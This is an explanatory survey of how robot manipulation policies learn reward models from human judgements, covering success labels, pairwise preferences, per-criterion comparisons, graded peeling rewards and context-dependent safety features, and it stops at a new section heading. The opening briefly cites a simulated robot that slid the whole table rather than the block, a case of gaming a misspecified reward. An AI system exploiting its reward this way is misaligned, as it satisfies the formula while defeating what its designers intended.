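# Learning robot reward models from human judgements of safety, efficiency and task success

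## How robots learn an objective from human judgements

Manipulation is robot work that moves or changes objects by contact, such as grasping, pouring, folding or cutting. The robot follows a policy, a function that turns what it senses into its next action. In much recent research, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually first train a VLA to imitate recordings of people operating the robot by remote control, which tends to produce a policy that succeeds some of the time. Improving it further requires practice and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A reward model provides this with a learned function that scores how good a rollout (one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish), or each moment of it, is.

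The reward is hard to specify because a robot can complete a task and still do it badly. A robot arm setting a table might put everything in the right place but take ten minutes, or let the plates fall the last few centimetres. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) opens with this task and lists criteria for doing it well: the layout of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, which includes not pointing a knife at them. An engineer could try to write a formula that covers all of these, but such formulas go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the whole table instead.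 The alternative is to show people what the robot did, collect their judgements and fit the reward model to those.

### What a success label leaves out

The cheapest judgement to collect is a success label, a yes-or-no record of whether the robot completed the task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, built a whole training method on it. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and π∗0.6 is their VLA, which folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso. A person labels each rollout, and the reward at time step $t$ follows from the label:

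$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the rollout ends at } t \text{ in success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if the rollout ends at } t \text{ in failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

A successful rollout therefore totals minus the number of steps it took. A failed one totals far less, because the team makes $C_{\text{fail}}$ large.

A single label at the end of an attempt doesn't identify which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a robot that struggles to fit the portafilter (the handled coffee holder) into an espresso machine because it gripped it at the wrong angle earlier. To find such mistakes, the team trains a value function, a network that uses the current images and instruction to predict how much reward is still to come. In a successful attempt, this corresponds to the number of steps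 remaining. An action's advantage is the reward over the next few steps, plus the predicted value after them, minus the predicted value before. For example, suppose the value function predicts 60 steps to go as the gripper closes on a fork. If the fork slips and the prediction ten steps later is 90 to go, the advantage is −10 − 90 + 60 = −40, which marks the grip as a bad action. The VLA then trains on all the actions, good and bad, each with a line of text stating whether its advantage was positive or negative. At run time, the team always supplies the positive line.

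This method more than doubled successful completions per hour on both the espresso and varied laundry tasks, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and cut failures by about half. These are the company's own figures. The conference version, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), also makes clear that the team tested each policy in the setting where it had collected that policy's practice rollouts, so the results are evidence only of improvement at one job in one place.

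The labels took several criteria into account. An espresso counted as a success only if the robot finished every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee. For laundry, raters judged the quality of the fold and where the item ended up, and for boxes they looked at damage and the stability of the stack. The team then merged these judgements into a single yes or no, which discarded information. Here is the same reward applied to four imaginary rollouts of setting a table, with one step per second, a limit of 200 seconds and a failure penalty of 1,000.

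| Rollout | What happened | Time | Label | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything in place, plates set down gently | 150 s | success | −150 |
| B | Everything in place, plates land with a bang, knife sweeps past a guest | 90 s | success | −90 |
| C | A plate breaks at the end | 90 s | failure | −1,090 |
| D | Gentle throughout, last fork still in the gripper at the limit | 200 s | failure | −1,200 |

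B beats A, since among successes only time counts. D ends up below the rollout with the broken plate, which few hosts would endorse. The team could of course add "no banging, no knives near guests" to the criteria for success, but then B becomes a failure on the same footing as C. A yes-or-no label turns every quality into a pass mark or ignores it. (Something like D is common in practice. Most of π∗0.6's failures in the stages of box assembly came from running out of time.)

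Pass-or-fail labels still work well when someone can name the fault in advance. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, and each rollout started from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. Two rounds of practice, with 600 rollouts in each, brought the success rate to 97%. Yes-or-no labels suit gentleness less well than collar position, because gentleness comes in degrees and people trade it against speed.

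### The kinds of judgement people give

A rater, meaning anyone who judges rollouts, can supply more than a yes or a no. Raters are most often asked for a pairwise preference, a statement that one of two rollouts is better, either overall or on a named criterion such as speed or carefulness. This is partly because people struggle to say how much reward a motion should get, which is the starting point of *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found comparisons easier for people than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average. However, a choice between two rollouts carries at most one bit of information. A full ranking of three carries up to about 2.6 bits, which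 is one reason Palan and colleagues asked for rankings.

Numerical scores can, in principle, give a reward model more information than preferences. Someone who scores two rollouts 80 and 75 has the same preference as someone who scores them 80 and 10, but the scores also show how large the difference is. This holds only if raters use the scale alike, and one person's 80 may be another's 60. RoboArena, a decentralised scheme for testing robot policies, collects both kinds of judgement. An evaluator chooses a task and runs several policies on the same robot from similar starting positions, without knowing which policy is which. According to Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) in *Position*, the evaluator then scores each rollout from 0 to 100, states a preference between two of them, and writes a short reason. Tian and colleagues use only the order that the scores imply among rollouts of the same task.

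A rubric splits an overall judgement into specific questions, such as whether the fold is straight, the box is damaged or the stack will stand. This makes raters check things they might overlook when forming a general impression. Physical Intelligence's raters filled in something close to a rubric for every rollout, and their answers could have supported a much more detailed reward than the single final label.

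Corrections provide a different kind of evidence because they show better behaviour as well as indicating that the robot's own was worse. In an intervention, a human operator takes over from the robot during a rollout and shows it how to recover from a mistake. Amin and colleagues mark every action in a correction as having positive advantage, whatever the value function predicts, which is reasonable if operators always act well. They concede, however, that operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. Operators are also unlikely to take over when a robot is only slightly slow, and the paper acknowledges that interventions do little to improve subtler aspects of a motion, such as overall speed.

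### From comparisons to a reward

To get from "A was better than B" to a number for each, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, the rule that the chance of preferring one rollout is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Write $R(A)$ for the total reward of rollout A. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

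The model uses the difference between two rollouts' rewards to predict which one a rater will prefer. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If a careful rollout A has a reward of 2.0 and a hasty rollout B has a reward of 1.0, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability $\sigma(2.0 - 1.0) \approx 0.73$.

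Training runs this backwards. The rewards start out arbitrary, the preferences are known, and an optimiser adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as it can. In symbols it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected})\big).$$

With the rewards above, a rater who prefers A adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss, and a rater who prefers B adds $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward gap equals the probability that the model gave to the option the rater rejected. A vote for A therefore pushes the gap wider with strength 0.27, while a vote for B pushes it narrower with strength 0.73. If seven of ten raters choose A, these pushes balance at a gap of $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$.

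If all ten raters choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap in reward grows, so something else has to limit the gap. Christiano and colleagues penalise large network weights, and they also assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability is then $0.9\,\sigma(x) + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95% however large the gap $x$, so a rater's occasional mistake does not distort the rewards much.

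The size of a reward gap therefore depends on how much raters disagree. Doubling both rewards in the example, to 4.0 and 2.0, raises the predicted preference for A from 73% to 88%, but assuming more erratic raters could cancel that increase exactly. Palan and colleagues multiply the reward by a parameter for how reliably people choose. The data constrain only the product of the two, so they cap the length of the reward's weight vector. This approach assumes that raters err in the way the formula describes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, models raters as choosing noisily according to Bradley-Terry, without knowing what biases real raters have, and warns that the inferred preferences may be poor as a result. If raters favour quick motions because they look competent, the formula will treat this as a real preference for speed.

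Now add 10 to both rewards. A has 12.0, B has 11.0, and

$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12} + e^{11}} = \frac{e^{10}\,e^{2}}{e^{10}\,(e^{2} + e^{1})} = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1}} \approx 0.73.$$

Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the common factor cancels. Rewards of −8.0 and −9.0 again give a prediction of 73% and the same loss. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards. A reward of 12 does not mean that the table is well set, because both rollouts may have smashed the plates, with A smashing fewer. Christiano and colleagues note that their learning problem leaves the absolute level of the rewards undetermined, so they rescale the rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread.

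Christiano and colleagues' reward model scores every time step and adds up the scores. Adding a constant of 0.01 per step therefore raises the total by 3 for a rollout of 300 steps and by 4 for one of 400. The constant cancels when raters compare clips of equal length, so those comparisons cannot determine it. But it affects comparisons between whole rollouts of different lengths, where a positive constant rewards taking longer and a negative one penalises it. Raters who see only two-second clips can object to a sluggish movement within a clip, but their answers provide almost no information about how much to penalise an extra minute.

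### Three meanings of calibration

Calibrating a reward model means adjusting it so that the order of its rewards, and where possible their size, matches human judgements. Calibration covers three separate tasks.

One test of a reward model is whether it ranks rollouts of the same task as humans do. Tian and colleagues measure this as the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which the model and the evaluator agree about which rollout was better. Five table-setting rollouts with five different scores make ten pairs, so a reward model that orders eight of them correctly gets 0.8, while guessing would get about 0.5. The measure is easy to interpret but a little blunt, because misordering rollouts scored 80 and 75 counts as much as misordering rollouts scored 80 and 10. A stricter test would also check whether the model gets the gaps right. For example, when it gives one rollout in a pair a 73%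 chance of being preferred, raters should choose that rollout about 73% of the time.

Making scores comparable across tasks is harder. If raters only compare table settings with each other and shirts with each other, each task has its own free constant, and nothing in the data links a 2.0 for a table to a 2.0 for a shirt. Developers often rescale the scores. Amin and colleagues, for example, divide predicted values by the longest rollout length for each task, so that every task runs from −1 to 0. This makes training on many tasks manageable, but the same score can then represent different amounts of work. A score of −0.5 means 100 seconds of remaining work on a task whose longest rollouts take 200 seconds, and 250 seconds where they take 500. For scores to mean the same thing across tasks, they need an anchor from outside the comparisons, such as a success label or a score with a fixed description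 for each level.

The last job, reweighting the terms of an existing objective, assumes that somebody has already listed what matters and that only the relative weights are missing. Palan and colleagues write the reward as $R = \mathbf{w} \cdot \Phi$, where $\Phi$ is a list of measured features of the rollout and $\mathbf{w}$ the weights to learn. Suppose the features for the table are time and peak force on a plate. A takes 150 seconds with a peak of 5 newtons, and B takes 90 seconds with a peak of 20. With weights of −0.01 per second and −0.02 per newton, A scores −1.6 and B −1.3, so B wins. If the force weight is −0.10 instead, A scores −2.0 and B −2.9, so A wins. The order flips at −0.04, so a single preference for A suggests that this rater would accept more than four extra seconds to reduce the peak force by one newton. Learning only the weights takes few judgements. But if no feature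 measures where the knife points, no choice of weights will keep it away from the guests.

### Where the methods come from

Early work on robot arms mostly adjusted the weights in the robot's objective. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, taught two-armed robots to do household chores and to handle goods at a grocery checkout, where a knife should stay away from people and eggs should travel upright and close to the counter. Users only had to improve slightly on the robot's proposed motion, not demonstrate an ideal one. They could tap a better motion in a ranked list on a tablet, or take hold of the arm and move one point of its path. The algorithm treated each correction as a comparison in which the user preferred the improved motion to the proposed one. Sadigh and colleagues studied how to choose which motions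 users compare. Every answer rules out some of the possible weights, as in the plate example, and their method constructs the pair of motions whose comparison should rule out the most. They tested it on simulated driving, where it found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions, and then in a study with real users. Palan and colleagues first used demonstrations to find the rough region of the weights, then used comparisons to narrow it down. Fifteen people trained a physical arm on a reaching task this way, in about half an hour each, and rated the result above that of learning from demonstrations alone.

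Christiano and colleagues had meanwhile replaced the list of features with a neural network that learned a reward from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They trained it on 700 human answers for each of eight simulated robot tasks. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula. The simulator mattered because it made new attempts easy to generate. Torne and colleagues judge that online training in this style needs too much data for physical robots. They instead train in batches on stored rollouts, as do Amin and colleagues. Newer reward models, such as those Tian and colleagues study, take a video and a written instruction and are meant to score tasks they were not specifically trained for.

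### What a reward model is for

Tian and colleagues distinguish three uses of a reward model. The first is training, in which the developer adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward of its rollouts. The second is choosing among candidate actions while the robot runs. The policy, which stays unchanged, might propose eight ways to pick up the next plate. The reward model scores a prediction of what the cameras would record for each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. The third is evaluation, in which the reward model replaces people who would otherwise watch hours of video to compare policies. They argue that calibration limits how well the reward model can serve all three uses. If it gives a high reward to a rollout that human raters would reject, the policy learns to repeat that behaviour in training, the robot executes the bad motion in action selection, and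 the failure goes unnoticed in evaluation.

The missing absolute level matters more for some of these uses than for others. Choosing among eight grasps requires only differences in reward, which comparisons provide. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect training on whole rollouts either, provided the constant does not grow with the length of the rollout. Differences in scale between tasks do affect training, because the task with larger rewards has more influence on the optimisation. For evaluation, comparisons can establish whether one policy sets the table better than another. But a reward model trained only on pairwise preferences can't determine whether either policy is good enough to work beside seated guests, because that requires an absolute level.

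## The case for comparing robot motions one criterion at a time

A robot has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate and has a spatula within reach. In one rollout it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. This example comes from the Stanford team that published Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) in June 2026. To say which rollout is better overall, a rater must decide how much hygiene matters compared with dropping the toast, and most people have no settled answer. The team found that these overall judgements produced noisy training data.

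Suppose ten raters watch the pair and split five to five on which rollout is better overall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is $\log(5/5) = 0$, so the reward model learns that the rollouts are equally good, though probably none of the raters thinks so. They disagree about how to weigh hygiene against handling the toast well, and a single verdict records only the result of that weighing. If they instead say separately which rollout was more hygienic and which handled the toast better, they will mostly give the same two answers, and the reward model learns a clear preference on each criterion.

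On this view, people can teach a robot about safety, speed and quality as long as they judge each one separately. Raters with different priorities can still contribute, because they only have to recognise which of two motions was faster, cleaner or gentler. Separate judgements also allow priorities to be set when the robot is used, which matters if a café and a hungry person at home want different things from it.

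### How Freeform Preference Learning works

A rater watches two rollouts side by side on a web page, types in the criteria that seem relevant, and judges which rollout was better on each one, or whether they were equivalent. The team discards ties. On the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 judgements, about five per pair, using 41 different names for the criteria. Many of these names were near-synonyms, and the team grouped them into six topics, the largest being plating quality, hygiene and speed.

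For setting a table, folding shorts and placing a cube in a bowl, the team chose the criteria in advance instead of leaving them to the raters. The paper also describes several rounds of shorts-folding in which raters supplied the criteria, which changed as the robot improved. Early on, raters mostly judged whether each fold happened. Once folding was reliable, they moved on to wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment, so a fixed rubric would have needed rewriting.

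One reward model then learns all the criteria. It starts from Qwen 3.5 VL, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) with about four billion parameters. Its input is a question, such as "What is the score for hygiene?", followed by frames from two cameras, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. The network outputs a number for each sampled moment, based on the frames up to that point, and these numbers add up to the rollout's reward on that criterion. Training applies the Bradley-Terry model to each criterion separately, so the difference between two rollouts' hygiene rewards predicts which one a rater will call more hygienic.

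The network receives the criterion as ordinary text, so it starts with similar representations of "cleanliness" and "hygiene", and training on judgements of one should help it learn the other.

To train the policy, the team first uses the reward model to rate every rollout in the dataset on each chosen criterion. The team then standardizes these rewards by subtracting the dataset's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If carefulness averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a rollout with a reward of 7.0 gets a carefulness score of 2.0. The team adds the scores to the robot's instruction, so a rollout of folding shorts might carry the text "fold the shorts, Quality of 1st fold: 2.2" and so on through ten criteria. The VLA π0.5, an openly released model from Physical Intelligence, then learns to imitate all the rollouts, good and bad, each paired with its own scores. When the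 robot runs, a person supplies the scores they want, and the policy produces the kind of motion that had such scores in training.

FPL learns in a similar way to π∗0.6, which uses a line of text that marks advantage as positive or negative. FPL replaces that line with several graded ones and takes the grades from people's comparisons rather than from success labels.

### What the robots learned

The team tested FPL on four tasks with a real robot arm, using 20 rollouts per method, and on two tasks in simulation. On the real robot, they compared FPL with imitating the original demonstrations, imitating those demonstrations plus any successful rollouts, and two versions of learning from a single overall preference. One version used as many pairs of rollouts as FPL, and the other used roughly as many judgements, which required three to six times as many pairs.

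| Success on the real robot | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation plus successful rollouts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, similar number of judgements | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

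The team's headline gain of 38 percentage points compares FPL's average with the 37% for imitation with successful rollouts, the best average among the alternatives. Against the best alternative on each task, FPL's lead averages 30 points. The cube task favours FPL because the team's sample instruction says only to put the cube in the bowl, and the robot needs the scores to identify which of three bowls to use. A policy without a score for each bowl has to guess, and the team describes the alternatives' placements as close to random. Without that task, FPL's lead over imitation with successful rollouts is 33 points, which is still large. The results for individual tasks are less certain, since one rollout in 20 changes a result by five points. In folding shorts, FPL beat the better of the two overall-preference policies by about five rollouts.

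The toast results fit the argument best. Policies trained on overall preferences succeeded in at most 10% of attempts, no better than plain imitation, while FPL reached 70%. FPL had five labels for each pair instead of one, but the extra labels don't explain the gap on this task, because the overall-preference version trained on a similar number of judgements (1,492) still did badly.

FPL also makes better use of raters' time. By the team's figures, raters judged single criteria about 1.85 times as fast as they gave overall verdicts, because they watch each pair once and then answer several questions. Five answers about one pair therefore take roughly 2.7 times as long as one overall verdict, but less time than five overall verdicts. For folding shorts, the team found it impractical to collect as many overall verdicts as FPL judgements and stopped at 1,336, which still took more time than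 the FPL judgements.

The team tested more alternatives in simulation, including a version of π∗0.6's advantage method, which is not in the real-robot results. In the rearrangement task, the robot must put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping either. In the peg task, it must place a nut on the right-hand one of two pegs. The demonstrations for the peg task include fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. In an inverted version, the same trained policy must use the left peg. Throughput combines how often and how quickly the robot succeeds, and all figures are averages over three training runs.

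| Simulated result | Rearrangement (success) | Right peg (throughput) | Left peg, inverted (throughput) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Imitation plus successful rollouts | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| FPL's rewards averaged, weighted imitation | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Advantage method | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall preference, same number of judgements | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
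| FPL | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

On rearrangement, policies trained on either kind of preference did far better than those trained on success labels, because the starting data contained few complete successes to learn from. FPL scored only slightly higher than overall preferences (0.84 against 0.79, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.06), which is weak evidence for separating the criteria. The peg task gives stronger evidence, because FPL placed the nut on the right peg every time and took about a third less time than the overall-preference policies. It was also faster than any right-peg demonstration in its data. It had apparently learned speed from the left-peg demonstrations and peg choice from the slow right-peg ones, and could combine the two on request.

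FPL's result on the inverted task is less impressive than the team suggests. The team says only FPL did well on both pegs with one policy, but the policies trained on overall preferences also reached the left peg in 96 to 97% of attempts. Presumably, asking them for a low overall score made them reproduce the placements that raters had rejected. Their weakness was that they were slow on both pegs.

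The method in the third row of the table uses the reward model FPL learned from separate criteria, but averages the scores and gives more weight to high-scoring rollouts during imitation. It succeeded on only 18% of rearrangement attempts. Asking raters about separate criteria was evidently not enough when training merged their answers. However, this method also changes the training procedure, so either that or the averaging could be responsible for the low success rate.

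Separate questions may also help the reward model identify when something good or bad happened. In one table-setting rollout, FPL's reward for each item rose around the time the robot put that item down. The reward from the model trained on overall verdicts instead spiked near the end, when the robot was not completing anything important. This is only one rollout, which the team selected as representative, but the mechanism is plausible because the answer to "which robot placed the cup better?" depends mainly on the part of the video that shows the cup.

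### Whether any task measured harm

None of the six tasks measured physical harm. The reported outcomes are success rates, times, errors in the formality of the table setting, and which bowl the cube ended up in. They don't include contact forces, breakages or the robot's distance from a person, and no task has the robot working beside anyone.

The closest result to a safety finding concerns dropped objects. According to the team, policies trained on success labels learned to put the tableware in the right places but often dropped the plates, while FPL also improved how the robot handled them. In the simulated rearrangement task, a drop counts as a failure. Raters also judged damage to the environment when the robot folded shorts and damage to the toast when it plated it, so the method can include criteria of this kind. But there is no test of whether asking for less damage produces less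 damage. The team lists carefulness, speed and damage among its criteria for setting a table, but the sample instruction for that task gives the robot scores only for the placement of four kinds of item and for formality.

The experiments therefore support judging quality as a separate criterion, and speed too, though only in simulation. The case for a separate safety criterion is an extrapolation that raters who can tell a clean transfer of toast from a dirty one should also be able to tell a gentle motion from a dangerous one. Naming the criterion also narrows down why a rater preferred a rollout, though not as much as a full statement of the rater's reasons would.

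### Grading a peel twice a second

Gentle, exact motion matters more when a robot is holding a knife. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm at Berkeley to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. Success is a matter of degree, since a peel can be too thick, too short or mediocre. Their method also collects judgements on each criterion separately, but it uses scores instead of comparisons and combines the scores before training the policy.

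The robot first learns to peel by imitation. An operator uses a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves in three dimensions, to steer the arm through 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. Two cameras on the wrist and a force sensor record the strokes. A policy trained on these recordings can keep the knife in contact with the surface, but its peels vary in quality.

An expert then grades the peels at two levels. Twice a second, the expert sorts the peel's thickness into one of six categories, from below nominal to excessive, with one for "not applicable". The expert also gives each whole peel a score from 0 to 9, where 3 means too short and 9 means long and thin. Lookup tables convert both kinds of label into numbers between 0 and 1. The tables differ by vegetable or fruit, because the same error in thickness matters more on a thin-skinned apple. A slice slightly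 above the nominal thickness gets 0.8 on an apple and 0.5 on a potato, while one well above it, but not excessive, gets 0.3 on an apple and 0.1 on a potato.

With $q$ for the thickness value and $w$ for the value of the whole peel, the reward at each moment is

$$r = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } q < 0.1 \\ \alpha q + (1-\alpha)\, w & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. A moment of nominal thickness within a long, thick apple peel ($w = 0.8$) gets $0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.97$. A moment of excessive thickness gets 0, however good the rest of the peel was. The rule thus gives thickness a veto over the overall impression in the worst cases.

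A reward model learns to predict these numbers from the recordings by regression, which fits the labelled values themselves, whereas Bradley-Terry training fits only the differences between rewards. The lookup tables therefore set the absolute level of the reward, which comparisons leave open. On peels not seen in training, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the expert's labels (where 1 is perfect), and the model ordered more than 90% of pairs correctly. Most of its errors were on peels that the expert had also found ambiguous.

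Lin and colleagues freeze the policy learned by imitation and improve on it by training a second network, called a residual policy, that adds a correction to each action. This network also learns by imitation, but the weight of each recorded moment rises exponentially with its reward, so the corrections move the robot's actions towards those with the highest rewards in the data. Freezing the original policy means the robot does not have to relearn how to keep the knife on the skin.

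Each condition had five trials per food. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the success rates and average scores on the scale from 0 to 9.

| Training after imitation | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (23–88) | 3.8 | 80% (38–96) | 5.9 |
| Thickness reward only | 40% (12–77) | 3.8 | 60% (23–88) | 4.0 |
| Whole-peel reward only | 0% (0–43) | 1.4 | 60% (23–88) | 4.4 |
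| Both rewards | 100% (57–100) | 7.1 | 100% (57–100) | 7.3 |

The reported improvement of up to 40% amounts to two more successful peels out of five for apples, and one more for potatoes. The intervals overlap widely, and Lin and colleagues caution that so few trials limit confidence in the smaller differences. The rise in average score on apples, from 3.8 to 7.1, is more persuasive, although it uses the same kind of rubric that the training labels came from. Training on either reward alone gave fewer successes than no further training. If that holds up with more trials, the two kinds of judgement together contain information that neither has alone.

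The tests of label detail gave clearer differences. With a yes-or-no label at each moment, the robot failed all ten trials, five on apples and five on potatoes. With one graded score for the whole peel, it succeeded twice on apples and never on potatoes. With detailed grades at every moment, it succeeded in all ten. This supports the complaint that yes-or-no labels discard information the robot needs. However, the way the training used the reward mattered about as much. When training used the same reward model but kept only the highest-scoring moments and imitated them equally, the robot never succeeded on apples and succeeded four times on potatoes.

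The study also tested whether the policy needs to sense force. The policy trained by imitation peeled potatoes successfully in 80% of trials (38–96) with the force sensor and 60% (23–88) without it, a difference of one trial. The average scores were 5.9 and 5.2. Switching the cameras from greyscale to colour reduced success to zero, probably because the texture of the skin interfered with the policy. This evidence leaves open whether force sensing helps, even in cutting, where it seems likely to matter.

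Merging the criteria worked very badly in the simulated rearrangement task, but it seems acceptable for peeling. This may be because a good peel is both thin and long, so the criteria mostly agree and a weighted sum loses little. In toast-plating, the criteria can conflict. Merging also requires somebody to choose the weights, and Lin and colleagues set both the lookup tables and $\alpha$ by hand for each food. All the labels came from one expert, so we can't tell how well the method would work with a second expert who prefers thicker peels. The criteria also concern only the peel, so a policy could score 9 while moving the knife in a way that would alarm anyone standing nearby.

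### When the same distance is safe with a spoon but not with a knife

The meaning of a criterion such as "keeps a safe distance" also depends on the situation. Thirty centimetres is plenty of room for a spoon but rather little for a carving knife, and a stove needs special care only when it is hot. A person's underlying preference for safety over speed may stay the same while the importance of a given distance changes.

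A method from June 2025, called calibrated features, represents this directly. "Calibrated" here means that a measurement is adjusted to its context, which is narrower than calibrating a whole reward model. A small neural network converts a measured feature of the robot's position, such as its distance from a person, into a value for how well the position respects the person's space, given what the robot is holding. The reward is a weighted sum of these converted values, whereas Palan and colleagues' method uses a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

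Suppose a robot carrying a spoon scores 0.8 for distance at 30 centimetres from a person and 1.0 at 60. With a knife it scores 0.1 and 0.7. If the distance score has a weight of 2, moving out to 60 centimetres adds 0.4 to the reward with the spoon and 1.2 with the knife. If the longer route takes ten extra seconds and each second lowers the reward by 0.08, the detour lowers it by 0.8, so the robot takes the detour with the knife but not with the spoon. A reward that puts a fixed weight on distance itself increases by the same amount for the extra 30 centimetres in both cases, so the robot detours either for every utensil or for none.

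People teach the conversion by comparing situations on one feature. A typical question shows two situations and asks which one has the robot at a more suitable distance from the stove, given the heat. The person can pick either situation or call it a tie. Because the question concerns only the stove, the answers do not depend on how much the person cares about speed. The robot can then learn the weights from a few ordinary preferences and reuse the converted features in new tasks.

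In simulation, the researchers compared their method with others that learn a shared representation from many different rewards. When only the distance from a person depended on context, their method predicted 83% of a simulated rater's choices correctly after five preferences about a new reward, against 69% for the best alternative. When all three of the environment's features depended on context, the figures were 79% and 75%. The simulated raters' true rewards were weighted sums of context-dependent features, as the method assumes, and real preferences may fit that form less well.

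Twelve people then taught their own preferences in person, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. Each answered 100 questions about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and another 100 about how a stove's heat should affect the distance of the robot's hand. The researchers told them that each set of 100 would take eight to ten minutes. For each feature, participants then inspected four unlabelled models, one using the plain distance and three trained on their first 25, first 50 or all 100 answers. They rated each model from 4 to 28 on how well it captured their preference. The plain distance averaged 12.3, and the trained models averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7. Even the 25-answer model scored statistically significantly higher than the plain distance, and most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers.

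This is good evidence that people can express a context-dependent preference through comparisons on one feature, and recognise it afterwards. But the participants judged coloured maps of positions on a screen, not a robot carrying a knife past someone, so the result is not yet evidence about robot behaviour. The researchers had also told them in advance which aspect of the context to think about. In a kitchen, somebody would first have to notice that sharpness matters and provide a way to measure it.

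The descriptions that participants wrote beforehand varied more than one might expect. Half asked only for sharper utensils to be kept further away. Among those who added conditions, one wanted a zone around the person that no utensil should enter, with a wider zone for sharper ones, and another did not mind where the spoon and spatula went. For the stove, seven of the twelve participants shared a general preference and five had their own variations.

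In simulation, the method also failed to learn that distance from a stove stops mattering when the stove is off. The researchers attribute this to drawing the compared situations at random, which can leave out important cases. In another test, the model missed the small region, far from a laptop, where a full cup should count as safe. Both errors make the robot more cautious than necessary, but gaps in the sampled situations could equally make it less cautious than it should be.

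### Who chooses the target scores

Comparing motions one criterion at a time postpones the overall judgement, but someone still has to decide how much each criterion matters. In the peeling study, Lin and colleagues decided this before training, when they fixed $\alpha$. With calibrated features, the robot learns the weights from further preferences. In FPL, whoever runs the robot must set a target score for every criterion. A person who asks for speed 2.0 and hygiene 0.5 has made the trade-off between speed and hygiene that raters found so hard in the toast example.

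The target scores are also limited because they are in standard units, which are relative to the rollouts in the dataset. In the earlier example, carefulness averaged 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a target of 2.0 corresponded to a reward of 7.0. If the next round of training uses better rollouts, with an average of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the same target corresponds to 8.0. If every rollout in the dataset is rough, a target of 2.0 gets the least rough of them. Like a single overall reward, a target score doesn't give an absolute level, so no target score means "safe enough".

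Asking for high scores on every criterion works when the criteria are compatible. The robot in the peg task could combine speed with the right-hand peg because nothing about that peg requires slowness. Speed and gentleness are less compatible, since a heavy plate generally lands harder when the robot sets it down faster. A request for the maximum of both may describe a motion that no rollout resembles, and the policy then has to extrapolate. Such gaps in the data are hard to avoid. Folding shorts has ten criteria, so even three levels for each (low, middle and high) give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible requests, against fewer than 300 recorded attempts at the task.

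Being able to steer the policy also creates a safety risk. FPL trains on bad rollouts as well as good ones, which is how the policy learns what a low score means. The policy can therefore produce careless motions if someone asks for them, or if an operator raises the target for speed and forgets the one for damage. This is one reason some researchers would make safety a constraint that no request can override, instead of one more score.

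The Stanford team leaves the automatic choice of target scores to future work. It also notes that the policy accepts only a fixed set of criteria. A user can ask for more or less speed or hygiene on each run, but adding a new criterion, such as which way the robot points a knife, requires new comparisons and another round of training.

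## The case for learning from the moments when an operator steps in

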